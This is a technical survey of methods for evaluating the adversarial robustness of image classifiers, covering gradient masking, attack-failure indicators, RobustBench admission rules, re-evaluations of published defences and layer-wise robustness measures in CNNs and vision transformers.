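An attack can fail because the classifier makes no errors within the perturbation budget or because the attack misses them. Measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to test the attack as well as the classifier. Attacks usually miss errors because of gradient masking, which leaves the errors in place but makes the gradients unhelpful for finding them. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines against such mistakes in 2019, yet in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two other researchers found that the developers of 13 newer defences had still overestimated the robustness of their models. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues argue that the guidelines are hard to apply by hand and propose automatic checks.

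### How attacks fail on fragile classifiers

Some defences process the image in a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, which may change the classifier's answer. JPEG compression also rounds values and causes the same problem. The symptom is a gradient of exactly zero or a software error message.

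The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real step $g$ when it computes the classifier's answer, but when it computes the gradient it pretends that $g$ returned its input unchanged:

$$
\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .
$$

This works well if $g(x)$ is close to $x$. If very large logits have made the gradient vanish, switching to the margin or ratio loss fixes the problem.

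Other defences add random noise or shift the image at random before classifying it. The gradient then differs from one query to the next, and a step that helps under one random draw may hurt under another. Pintor and colleagues detect this by sampling 100 points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 of the image and measuring how much the loss changes. If it changes by 10% or more on average, they consider the gradient unreliable. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $K$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

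$$
\bar g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(x;r_k),y\big).
$$

Averaging the gradient over 20 independent draws reduces its random error to about 22% of the error from a single draw, but each step takes 20 times as much computation. Averaging over small random changes to the image also helps against a deterministic classifier with a very uneven loss.

Gradient masking can occur without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks. Randomness also doesn't always cause masking. In the same paper, ordinary PGD without averaging was very effective against an ensemble that picked at random among normally trained networks, because the networks shared an architecture and the same altered images fooled all of them. The same attack failed when the networks were more diverse.

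An attack can also fail because its loss is poorly chosen. Some defences have an extra output for suspicious images, and an attack that only lowers the correct class's score may cause the classifier to reject the image instead of mislabelling it. Such an attack often fails even with an unlimited budget. The evaluator then has to change the loss, for example by penalising the rejection output. Attacking a simplified copy of the classifier, such as one without its JPEG step, causes a similar problem. The altered images fool the copy but not the real classifier. Including the missing step in the attack fixes this.

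If an attack stops too early, its loss is usually still improving. Pintor and colleagues flag a run if its last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, if the loss rose from 0.4 to 2.4 and the last ten steps added 0.05, they contributed 2.5% of the improvement, so the attack needs more or larger steps.

Faulty attack code is harder to notice. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even if only an earlier point had fooled the classifier. The researchers fixed this with a wrapper like AttackBench's.

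### A sequence of checks

Pintor and colleagues test the gradients on a few images before running the full attack, because a full run with useless gradients wastes computation. Together with the sanity tests of Carlini and colleagues, this gives the following order:

1. On about ten images, check that the gradient exists and that the loss hardly changes for tiny changes to the image. If it fails, apply BPDA or EOT.
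2. Run the attack with larger and larger budgets. Accuracy must keep falling, and must reach zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
3. Compare attacks image by image. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a white-box attack should beat random noise, gradient-free attacks and images transferred from another network.
4. Switch the protection off. The attack must succeed when the random draw is fixed, and when the components meant to provide robustness are gone.
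5. Run the attack on a classifier that is known to be breakable.
6. Double the number of steps and see whether more images fail.
7. Measure the saved images independently of the attack code. Each must lie within the budget and fool the complete classifier.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, shows the value of testing a large perturbation budget. At $\varepsilon=255/255$ the attacker may replace the whole image, so accuracy should be zero. But every iterative attack that used cross-entropy left a ResNet-20 with some accuracy, 16% in one case. Only the single-step FGSM reached zero, on one version of the network. This is also a warning sign, because more steps should never make an attack weaker.

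Carlini and colleagues suggest testing random noise on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random samples. If noise or a gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs fixing. Gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised classifiers, so their failure on such a classifier is no evidence that its gradients are sound.

An evaluator can check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a version of the classifier that is known to be breakable. In a procedure by Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator replaces the network's final layer and trains the new layer so that every test image has a differently classified image within the budget. If the attack fails on any test image, it is too weak.

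Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass all their checks and still be ineffective, while some of the strongest defences fail a few. A failed check is a reason to investigate the attack, but does not by itself prove the classifier is fragile.

### What the indicators found in earlier defences

Pintor and colleagues tested their indicators on seven published defences, using 100 images for each. They repeated the original attack, ran APGD with two losses, and then repaired the original attack according to the indicators. These are the robust accuracies in percent:

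| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | vanished gradients | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | uneven loss | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | randomness | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble with diverse predictions | only 10 steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
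| Detector of adversarial images | tiny gradients, too few steps | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | attacked a copy without it | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | stuck in the rejection class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

On four of the seven defences, the better of the two APGD runs came within two points of the repaired attack. An evaluator who ran both losses would have avoided most of the error on those four without diagnosing why the original attack failed. APGD remained far from the repaired attack's results on the defences with an uneven loss, randomness or JPEG compression, where changing the loss cannot restore the missing information. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, so the 9% robust accuracy it measured is probably too high.

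Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators detect known faults, but provide less evidence about how often they raise false alarms. Two evaluations without known faults, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators.

Pintor and colleagues also applied APGD to six more recent networks, most of them from RobustBench. Even with an unlimited budget, the attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong. A search that gets stuck far from the original image is faulty, but it may still find the errors within 8/255. These failures are a good reason to attack the networks with another loss, but only lower accuracies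 under that attack would show that the published ones are wrong.

### RobustBench's admission rules and warnings

RobustBench avoids many of these failures by excluding the classifiers on which they are most likely. Croce and colleagues admit a classifier to the leaderboard only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time it receives the same image.
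- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Developers must also provide a public paper and the trained network so the organisers can repeat the evaluation. If developers submit only their own AutoAttack result, the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it later. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

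AutoAttack warns if a classifier appears to break one of these conditions. It also warns if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points (20 images out of 10,000) below the result of the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues described this second warning in 2021, it flagged one leaderboard entry, the network whose claimed 52.4% eventually fell to 7.40%. Pintor and colleagues point out that the warning can miss flawed evaluations, because Square has to find the errors without gradients, which is harder and takes more computation.

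### Randomised classifiers

A classifier that draws new noise for each query may label the same altered image "cat" once and "dog" the next time. Robust accuracy then needs a new definition. If the attacker gets one attempt per image, a natural choice is the probability of a right answer at the worst allowed change:

$$
\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{rand}}(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\Pr_r\!\left[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta;r)=y_i\right].
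$$

Suppose the worst change makes the classifier wrong in 60% of draws, so the image contributes 0.4 to the sum. But an attacker who can upload the same image three times has a 1 − 0.4³ = 94% chance of at least one error, so the threat model must state the number of attempts.

AutoAttack has a "rand" option for randomised classifiers. It runs only APGD, with cross-entropy and then with the ratio loss, and averages the gradients over several draws. Averaging removes much of the noise in the gradient, but it does not help if another part of the classifier also masks the gradient.

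### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. Their classifier receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They argued that an attack on the final output leaves most earlier layers largely unaffected, so the classifier combines predictions from many layers. Under the "rand" variant of AutoAttack at 8/255, their best version kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100. The best leaderboard entries at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%, although a randomised classifier is not eligible for the leaderboard.

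The figures came from 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 version, only 37.3% of the images withstood both APGD attacks. The higher headline figure probably comes from classifying the saved images again with new noise, which turned some errors into correct answers.

The method for combining the layers, called CrossMax, limits the influence of any single layer. Suppose three layers assign these scores to "cat" and "dog":

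| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's highest score | Dog, after subtracting the layer's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |

With a plain average of the layers' scores, "dog" wins by 4.0 to 3.7 because an attack has strongly fooled layer C. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score, which is 0 for both classes here, and uses one of the top values left for each class as its final score. With the second-highest value, "cat" wins by 0 to −1.

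This also removes most of the gradient. In the example, the result depends only on layer B, so slightly raising the dog score in layer A changes nothing. PGD therefore gets no information about layer A until A's score passes B's, when the gradient abruptly switches to a different layer.

Before designing a new attack, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found two signs that the original attack might be unreliable. A plot of the loss around an image had large spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random draw. The original attack also found an error in only 60% of the tests in Zimmermann's procedure, although every test contained one.

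They trained the defence with its official code, which produced a single network rather than the strongest combination. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Their own attack used only known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average and attacked this smoother copy of the classifier, averaging over random draws. They then refined the altered images with a few steps on the real classifier, repeated this refinement several times, and tested the resulting images with fresh noise.

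Their first version incorrectly reported 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round of the attack measured its budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. A pixel value could therefore move by up to 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after 20, so the results were not upper bounds on robust accuracy at 8/255. Comparing the saved images with the originals would have revealed the mistake immediately.

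Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected the attack. Under the corrected attack, the network's accuracy is 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Most of the gap remains, and AutoAttack had overestimated the network's robustness by about 51 and 34 points, respectively.

Fort, one of the defence's two developers, reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This is well above the first re-evaluation but less than half of the original claim. He also objects that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly labelled an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain, as the classifier did. If an attack changed the correct label, it was not a fair test on that image. But two images are very weak evidence,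 and only a survey covering all the successful attacks could show how much this effect lowers the measured accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude from this case that a network can have interpretable gradients and still fail on most images. The gradients are interpretable in that unlimited attacks on this defence produce pictures that resemble the target class, as they do on many robust networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this resemblance as a sign of robustness.

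### Masking after adversarial training

Adversarial training is usually considered safe from gradient masking, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found exceptions. TRADES trains a network to classify the original image correctly and to give similar outputs for an attacked copy, with a weight $\beta$ on the second goal. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds:

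| Training run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who selects networks by PGD accuracy would choose the unstable network, which is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square, which needs no gradients, succeeds on far more images than PGD, so the checklist's comparison of attacks reveals the problem.

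How often this happens depends on the training settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. With batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta=1$, seven at $\beta=3$ and none at $\beta=6$. With batches of 512 images, no run at $\beta=3$ was unstable.

They suspect that the network adapts to the particular attack used in training. During some unstable periods, its accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on the originals, although a working attack should lower accuracy. Some networks later recovered without intervention.

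To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a point $x^k$ reached by the attack, it estimates how much more the loss could rise within the budget if the loss were linear:

$$
\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(f(x^k),y)\right\rangle .
$$

In the two-pixel example with $\varepsilon=0.10$, FOSC is 0.34 at the random start and 0 in the corner where PGD ended. A high value at the end of an attack means the search has not converged. A low value is less informative, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient has vanished. FOSC can therefore detect the uneven loss of these TRADES networks but would not detect saturated logits.

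### Diffusion purification

A purification defence tries to clean the image before classifying it. Diffusion purification adds random noise, then uses a generative network to remove it in many small steps, ideally along with the attacker's changes. The randomness makes the defence harder to attack, and so does the large amount of computation needed to take the full gradient through up to several hundred steps.

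Evaluators have often replaced that gradient with an approximation. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works reasonably well on JPEG compression and simple filters because these leave a clean image almost unchanged. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so the assumption that the output equals the input fails.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. An attack with approximate gradients left 69% accuracy on 100 images at 8/255. At 64/255 it did no better than random noise, so its gradients contained no useful information. A 100-step PGD attack that averaged over random draws left 14.1% of 64 initially correct images correctly classified. It took two days on two A100 GPUs.

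Other evaluations have also lowered the original claims, though by different amounts. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found 45.83%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses under correct gradients and enough random draws. They got the same result when the defence purified the image several times and took a majority vote.

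Tests of newer defences are stronger. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with 20 random draws per step, but it still relies on an approximation where the full gradient is impractical to compute. The remaining gradient error may inflate such a defence's score but not the AutoAttack score of a deterministic network, so the two are hard to compare.

### Standard or adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular classifier under test. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without an adaptive attack fundamentally flawed, because existing attacks and their settings suit existing defences and may fail on a new one. The re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues supports this view. In it, an experienced attacker used existing techniques to find errors that AutoAttack had missed on about half of the CIFAR-10 images.

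Croce and colleagues agree that adaptive attacks are valuable, but see practical problems with relying on them alone. An earlier website, RobustML, depended on outside researchers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. Adaptive attacks also vary in skill and effort. If specialists attack one network for a month and developers attack their own for an afternoon, the first network may score lower only because it was attacked more thoroughly. A new attack can also contain new mistakes, as the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack did.

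Automating the adaptation partly solves the problem. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, which tries many losses and settings on each classifier and finds somewhat lower accuracies than AutoAttack, but requires much more computation. It is still limited to the options its designers included.

RobustBench publishes the AutoAttack result and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For networks that meet its admission rules, the two are usually close enough for the AutoAttack result to support a comparison. An evaluator should not rank a randomised classifier, a purifier or a network that combines layers in an unusual way on its AutoAttack result alone; someone should first attack the unusual component directly.

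## Measuring robustness at layers inside the network

Robust accuracy depends only on the classifier's final answer, so it doesn't show where in the network an attack takes effect. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the logits. In a ResNet, a few layers form a block, and each block adds its result to the activations it received. To measure robustness inside the network, an evaluator has to choose a layer set, the list of layers to test.

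Write $h_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on image $x$, and $g_l$ for the rest of the network, so that $f(x)=g_l(h_l(x))$. A layer set can serve three different tests:

- To read the damage, the evaluator attacks the final answer as usual and compares $h_l(x+\delta)$ with $h_l(x)$ at each chosen layer. This shows where the effects of an ordinary attack become visible.
- To target a layer, the evaluator looks for a pixel change $\delta$ that disturbs $h_l$ instead of the final answer. This shows whether an attacker can mislead that layer through the image, and whether other layers fail with it.
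- To perturb the activations, the evaluator leaves the image alone and adds a change directly to $h_l(x)$. This shows how much disturbance the remaining layers $g_l$ tolerate, whether or not any image could cause it.

### Reading the damage with linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts the class from one layer's activations. The evaluator freezes the network and trains only the probe. The probe's accuracy on clean images measures how much class information a linear classifier can extract at that layer, and its accuracy on attacked images measures how much it can still extract under attack.

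Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained probes on the layers of a ResNet152 they had adapted to CIFAR-10. They then attacked the network's final answer at 8/255 on 128 images. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly in most layers but collapsed near the end, where the probability of the attacker's chosen class also rose. When the attack makes the network label a picture of a dog as a car, a probe halfway through usually still labels it as a dog.

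"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" describes intermediate predictions as inherently robust to attacks on the full classifier. This robustness is narrow, because those attacks were not optimized to fool the probes that make the intermediate predictions. A probe's accuracy under such an attack is therefore not a worst case for its layer, and an attack on the probe itself may find many more errors.

Early layers have low probe accuracy even before any attack, because their class information is in a form that a linear classifier cannot use well. An accuracy of 57% under attack is a small drop from 60% but a large one from 95%, so the evaluator should report accuracy both with and without the attack.

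### Reading the damage from the activations

Probes need training, but an evaluator can also compare clean and attacked activations directly. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, measure the relative change at each layer:

$$
c_l(x)=\frac{\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}.
$$

Layer Sustainability Analysis divides the length of the change in a layer's activations by the length of the original activations, so a value of 0.1 means that the change is a tenth as long as the original. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this value over images and layers. It marks a layer as vulnerable if the layer's value exceeds $\mu$ by more than $\eta\sigma$, where the evaluator chooses $\eta$.

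Suppose the relative changes at five layers are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 for one image. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.30, so with $\eta=1$ only the last layer counts as vulnerable. The same is true in a second network whose changes are all one tenth as large. The rule can therefore be used to identify the weakest layers within one network, but not to compare the robustness of two networks.

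The size of a change in a layer's activations does not determine whether the network's answer changes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations for a cat image are 1.1 and 5, and the network answers "cat" whenever the first exceeds 1. Lowering the first activation by 0.2 changes the answer, although the change is only 4% of the activation vector's L2 norm. Raising the second by 3, which is 59% of the norm, has no effect.

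Representation similarity instead compares how a layer arranges a whole set of images relative to one another. The usual measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold one image's clean activations and the same row of $Y$ its attacked activations, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Then

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},
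$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 for the same arrangement and 0 for unrelated ones. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, it does not change if all activations grow by the same factor, or if the whole arrangement is rotated or mirrored. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose neurons have no common order.

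The same property is a weakness when CKA is used to measure damage. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, with an activation of −1 for every cat and 1 for every dog, and an attack reverses all the signs. Every cat now has a dog's activation and every dog has a cat's, but CKA between the original and attacked activations is still 1.

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare networks' activations on clean images with those on the same images attacked by 20 steps of PGD. In networks without adversarial training, the activations hardly changed in up to a third of the layers, all near the start, but their similarity fell almost to zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked activations stayed similar throughout. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from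 the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same difference between the two kinds of network, regardless of the learning scheme.

Despite the high similarity, the attack in Cianfarani and colleagues' study made an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet, misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on clean images to 44.2% under attack. Cianfarani and colleagues also acknowledge earlier evidence that CKA can miss the removal of components that matter for accuracy, but argue that this doesn't affect how they use it.

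### The t-SNE overlap score

*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) measured how far attacked images move from their originals at each layer of two CIFAR-10 networks. The networks were a hand-designed WRN-28-10 and DENSER, whose architecture came from an evolutionary search. Both were pretrained, without any defence.

They randomly split the 10,000 test images into two class-balanced halves of 5,000 and analysed one half, repeating this for ten different splits. Mean clean accuracy was 94.84% for WRN-28-10 and 93.68% for DENSER. They attacked the correctly classified images with three versions of APGD, each with 100 steps and no restarts, at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. All three attacks reduced both networks' accuracy almost to zero.

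For each layer they then applied t-SNE, a method that places long lists of numbers as points on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep close neighbours together. Write $u_i$ for the position of clean image $i$ on the map and $u_i'$ for the position of its attacked version. The score is the share of images whose attacked version lies closer than the nearest clean image of another class:

$$
S_l=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\!\left[\|u_i'-u_i\|<\min_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\|u_j-u_i\|\right].
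$$

If a clean cat image is 3 units from the nearest image of another class, such as a dog, it counts as overlapping when its attacked version is 2 units away but not when that version is 4 units away. A score of 1 means every pair of clean and attacked images overlaps.

The detailed results are for APGD with cross-entropy. In both networks, the score was close to 1 in the first layers. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, it fell below 0.4 and stayed there from the 23rd of 28 convolutions (layers that slide small filters across their input) in WRN-28-10, and only from the last of 10 in DENSER. Valentim and colleagues conclude that a larger share of convolutions learn fragile representations in WRN-28-10 (over 20%) than in DENSER (10%).

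The $\ell_\infty$ attack caused damage earlier in the network. In WRN-28-10, the score was almost zero everywhere after the first block of the last group. In DENSER, it dropped sharply at the fourth convolution, rose back to almost 1, and then fell again, reaching zero at the last convolution. A score near 1 therefore doesn't prove that the attack's effect has gone, because a change too small to separate the points on the map may still grow in later layers.

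The gap between 20% and 10% amounts to only one convolution in DENSER, which has so few that each counts for ten percentage points. If the fall had come one convolution earlier, the share would have been almost the same as in WRN-28-10. The count for WRN-28-10 also includes three convolutions on shortcuts, which run beside a block. Without them, the fall comes at the 20th of 25 convolutions, and the fragile share rises from 21% to 24%.

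The study has one trained model per architecture, so the difference may come from training as well as from design. Valentim and colleagues tried to retrain the models but could not reproduce the results of the pretrained WRN-28-10, which they take as a sign that training matters. The ten splits can't separate the effects of training and design, because they change the images but not the weights. Neither network had any defence, and the pattern may differ in adversarially trained networks.

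The t-SNE map is another source of error because it distorts distances, especially between points that are far apart. Each layer also gets a new map, so a distance of three units may not mean the same thing in different layers. An evaluator can check the result by applying the same overlap rule to distances between the original activations.

### Aiming a pixel attack at a hidden layer

To target a hidden layer, the evaluator can run PGD with the loss of a probe at that layer in place of the classifier's own loss. Another method needs no probe. Khalooei and colleagues describe an earlier attack that makes the layer's activations resemble those of a guide image $x_g$ from another class:

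$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x_g)\|_2^2 .
$$

Both methods change only the pixels, within the usual budget.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used probes to test whether an attack on one layer also fools the others. On the same ResNet152, they attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 in turn, with 512 attacks at 8/255, and measured the accuracy of the probes at all layers each time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but barely changed at distant ones. Attacks on early layers mainly fooled early probes, and the same pattern held for middle and late layers.

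An evaluator can arrange such results in a matrix, where $R_{ab}$ is the accuracy of the probe at layer $b$ under an attack on layer $a$. Each diagonal entry $R_{aa}$ is a layer's robust accuracy when that layer is attacked, and here these entries were zero. The row for an attack on the final answer contains the much higher accuracies from the earlier probe experiment. The same middle layer can therefore look robust or completely fragile, depending on which entry the evaluator reports.

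The experiment shows that an attack on one layer does not automatically fool distant layers. One perturbation of the image might still fool every layer, since none of these attacks tried to do that. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their defence on this weak transfer, and a later attack defeated it on most images by targeting the layers' combined prediction.

Hidden layers can also help an attacker find errors in the final answer. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, propose a Latent Attack with two alternating steps. It first finds a small change to a layer's activations that makes the remaining layers answer wrongly, and then looks for a pixel change that reproduces those activations as closely as possible. It left these accuracies on adversarially trained networks:

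| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD | Steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 |

The attack did clearly better only on MNIST, and the figures come from the best layer for each dataset. An evaluator who tries many layers should include the queries used on every layer in the attack's query total.

### Perturbing the activations directly

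Kumari and colleagues also attacked hidden activations without going through the pixels. They treated the layers after layer $l$ as a classifier of their own and ran PGD on its input $h_l(x)$. This needs a budget for activations, which have no natural range like the 0 to 1 of pixels. They based it on the changes that an ordinary pixel attack causes at that layer:

$$
\varepsilon_l\ \propto\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_l(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})-h_l(x_i)\|_\infty .
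$$

Adversarially trained networks for several datasets were less accurate when attacked at a hidden layer than when attacked at the input pixels. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, though it rose again near the end of the network. Kumari and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects the input but leaves hidden layers highly vulnerable.

The conclusion holds for an attacker who can change activations, but such an attacker already controls the inside of the classifier. An attacker who can change only pixels may be unable to produce the harmful activations. The budget $\varepsilon_l$ makes this likely because it is set to the largest change in any one neuron but applies to every neuron. If a pixel attack changes one neuron by 2 and 999 others by 0.1, a budget of 2 lets the evaluator change all 1,000 by 2.

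A robust network can also have fragile later layers. If the early layers shrink every change to a tenth of its size and the later layers enlarge it tenfold, the later layers are very sensitive, but the network as a whole doesn't enlarge changes. Kumari and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that robust parts can make a network more robust but aren't necessary for it to be robust.

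The hidden-layer results may still be useful to developers. Kumari and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network with attacks on one hidden layer as well as on pixels, and its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 53.04%, compared with 46.19% after more training with pixel attacks alone. The higher figure is for the best layer. Higher PGD accuracy can also come from gradient masking, so the gain needs to be tested with stronger attacks.

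A single perturbation budget for a whole layer ignores that its neurons' activations may vary on very different scales. A change of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for a neuron with a standard deviation of 1, but 50 standard deviations for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) correct for this by multiplying each neuron's change by that neuron's standard deviation, so a change of 0.5 before scaling always shifts the activation by half a standard deviation.

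The correction was applied inside BigGAN, an image generator, not inside the classifiers under test. Changes to BigGAN's early layers alter large features such as an object's shape, while changes to its late layers alter fine ones such as texture. The table gives the average size of the change that made each ImageNet classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class. Larger values mean greater robustness, and only values in the same column are comparable.

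| Classifier | All layers | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained against $\ell_2$ changes | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50 trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, no adversarial training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The two adversarially trained classifiers are the most robust when the last six layers change and the least robust when the first six do, so a test that used only one of these layer sets would favour one kind of training. Using all layers hides this difference because three of the four classifiers then score about the same.

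In the table, three of the values for all layers exceed the corresponding values for the middle six layers, by 13 to 15. A perfect search on the same images could not produce this result, because an attacker who may change all layers can choose to change only the middle six. The method gradually relaxes its limit until it finds an error, and it probably missed smaller changes when it had more layers to adjust.

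### Layer results on vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, CLS, collects the information that the last layer uses to predict the class. In each block, an attention step exchanges information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The block adds both results to the tokens it received.

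Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, examined a ViT-B with 12 such blocks. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and altered each one until its final CLS token resembled that of a randomly chosen target image. At every block they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked tokens, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They number the blocks from 0 to 11:

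| Blocks | CLS token of the attacked image |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | remains very similar to the clean one |
| 3 to 8 | gradually moves away from it |
| 9 to 11 | moves away sharply and approaches the target's |

This resembles the pattern in convolutional networks without adversarial training, where early layers also change little. Islam and colleagues infer that the decisive changes are already present in the early blocks in a hidden form, and suggest defending those blocks. Their inference is almost certainly correct, because later blocks receive all their information about the image through the earlier ones. But this doesn't show that the early blocks cause the error, since the later blocks turn a small difference into a wrong answer.

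Islam and colleagues' results also depend on where in a block they measured. For image-patch tokens, the MLP outputs began to diverge in the middle blocks, and the attention outputs diverged strongly in the last ones. The block outputs, which include everything added so far, stayed more similar even at the end. They suggest that these running sums preserve some of the original information.

The sums can also hide a change in the MLP output. Suppose a token's vector is (10, 0) before the MLP, which adds (0, 1) for the clean image and (0, −1) for the attacked one. The two MLP outputs point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. The block outputs, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

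The study covers one ViT, and its attack pulls an image's representation towards that of a particular target image. Ordinary attacks, which aim to change the predicted class, may alter the representations differently. The attack's stopping rule allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 36, twelve times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0 if both use the 0 to 1 input scale.

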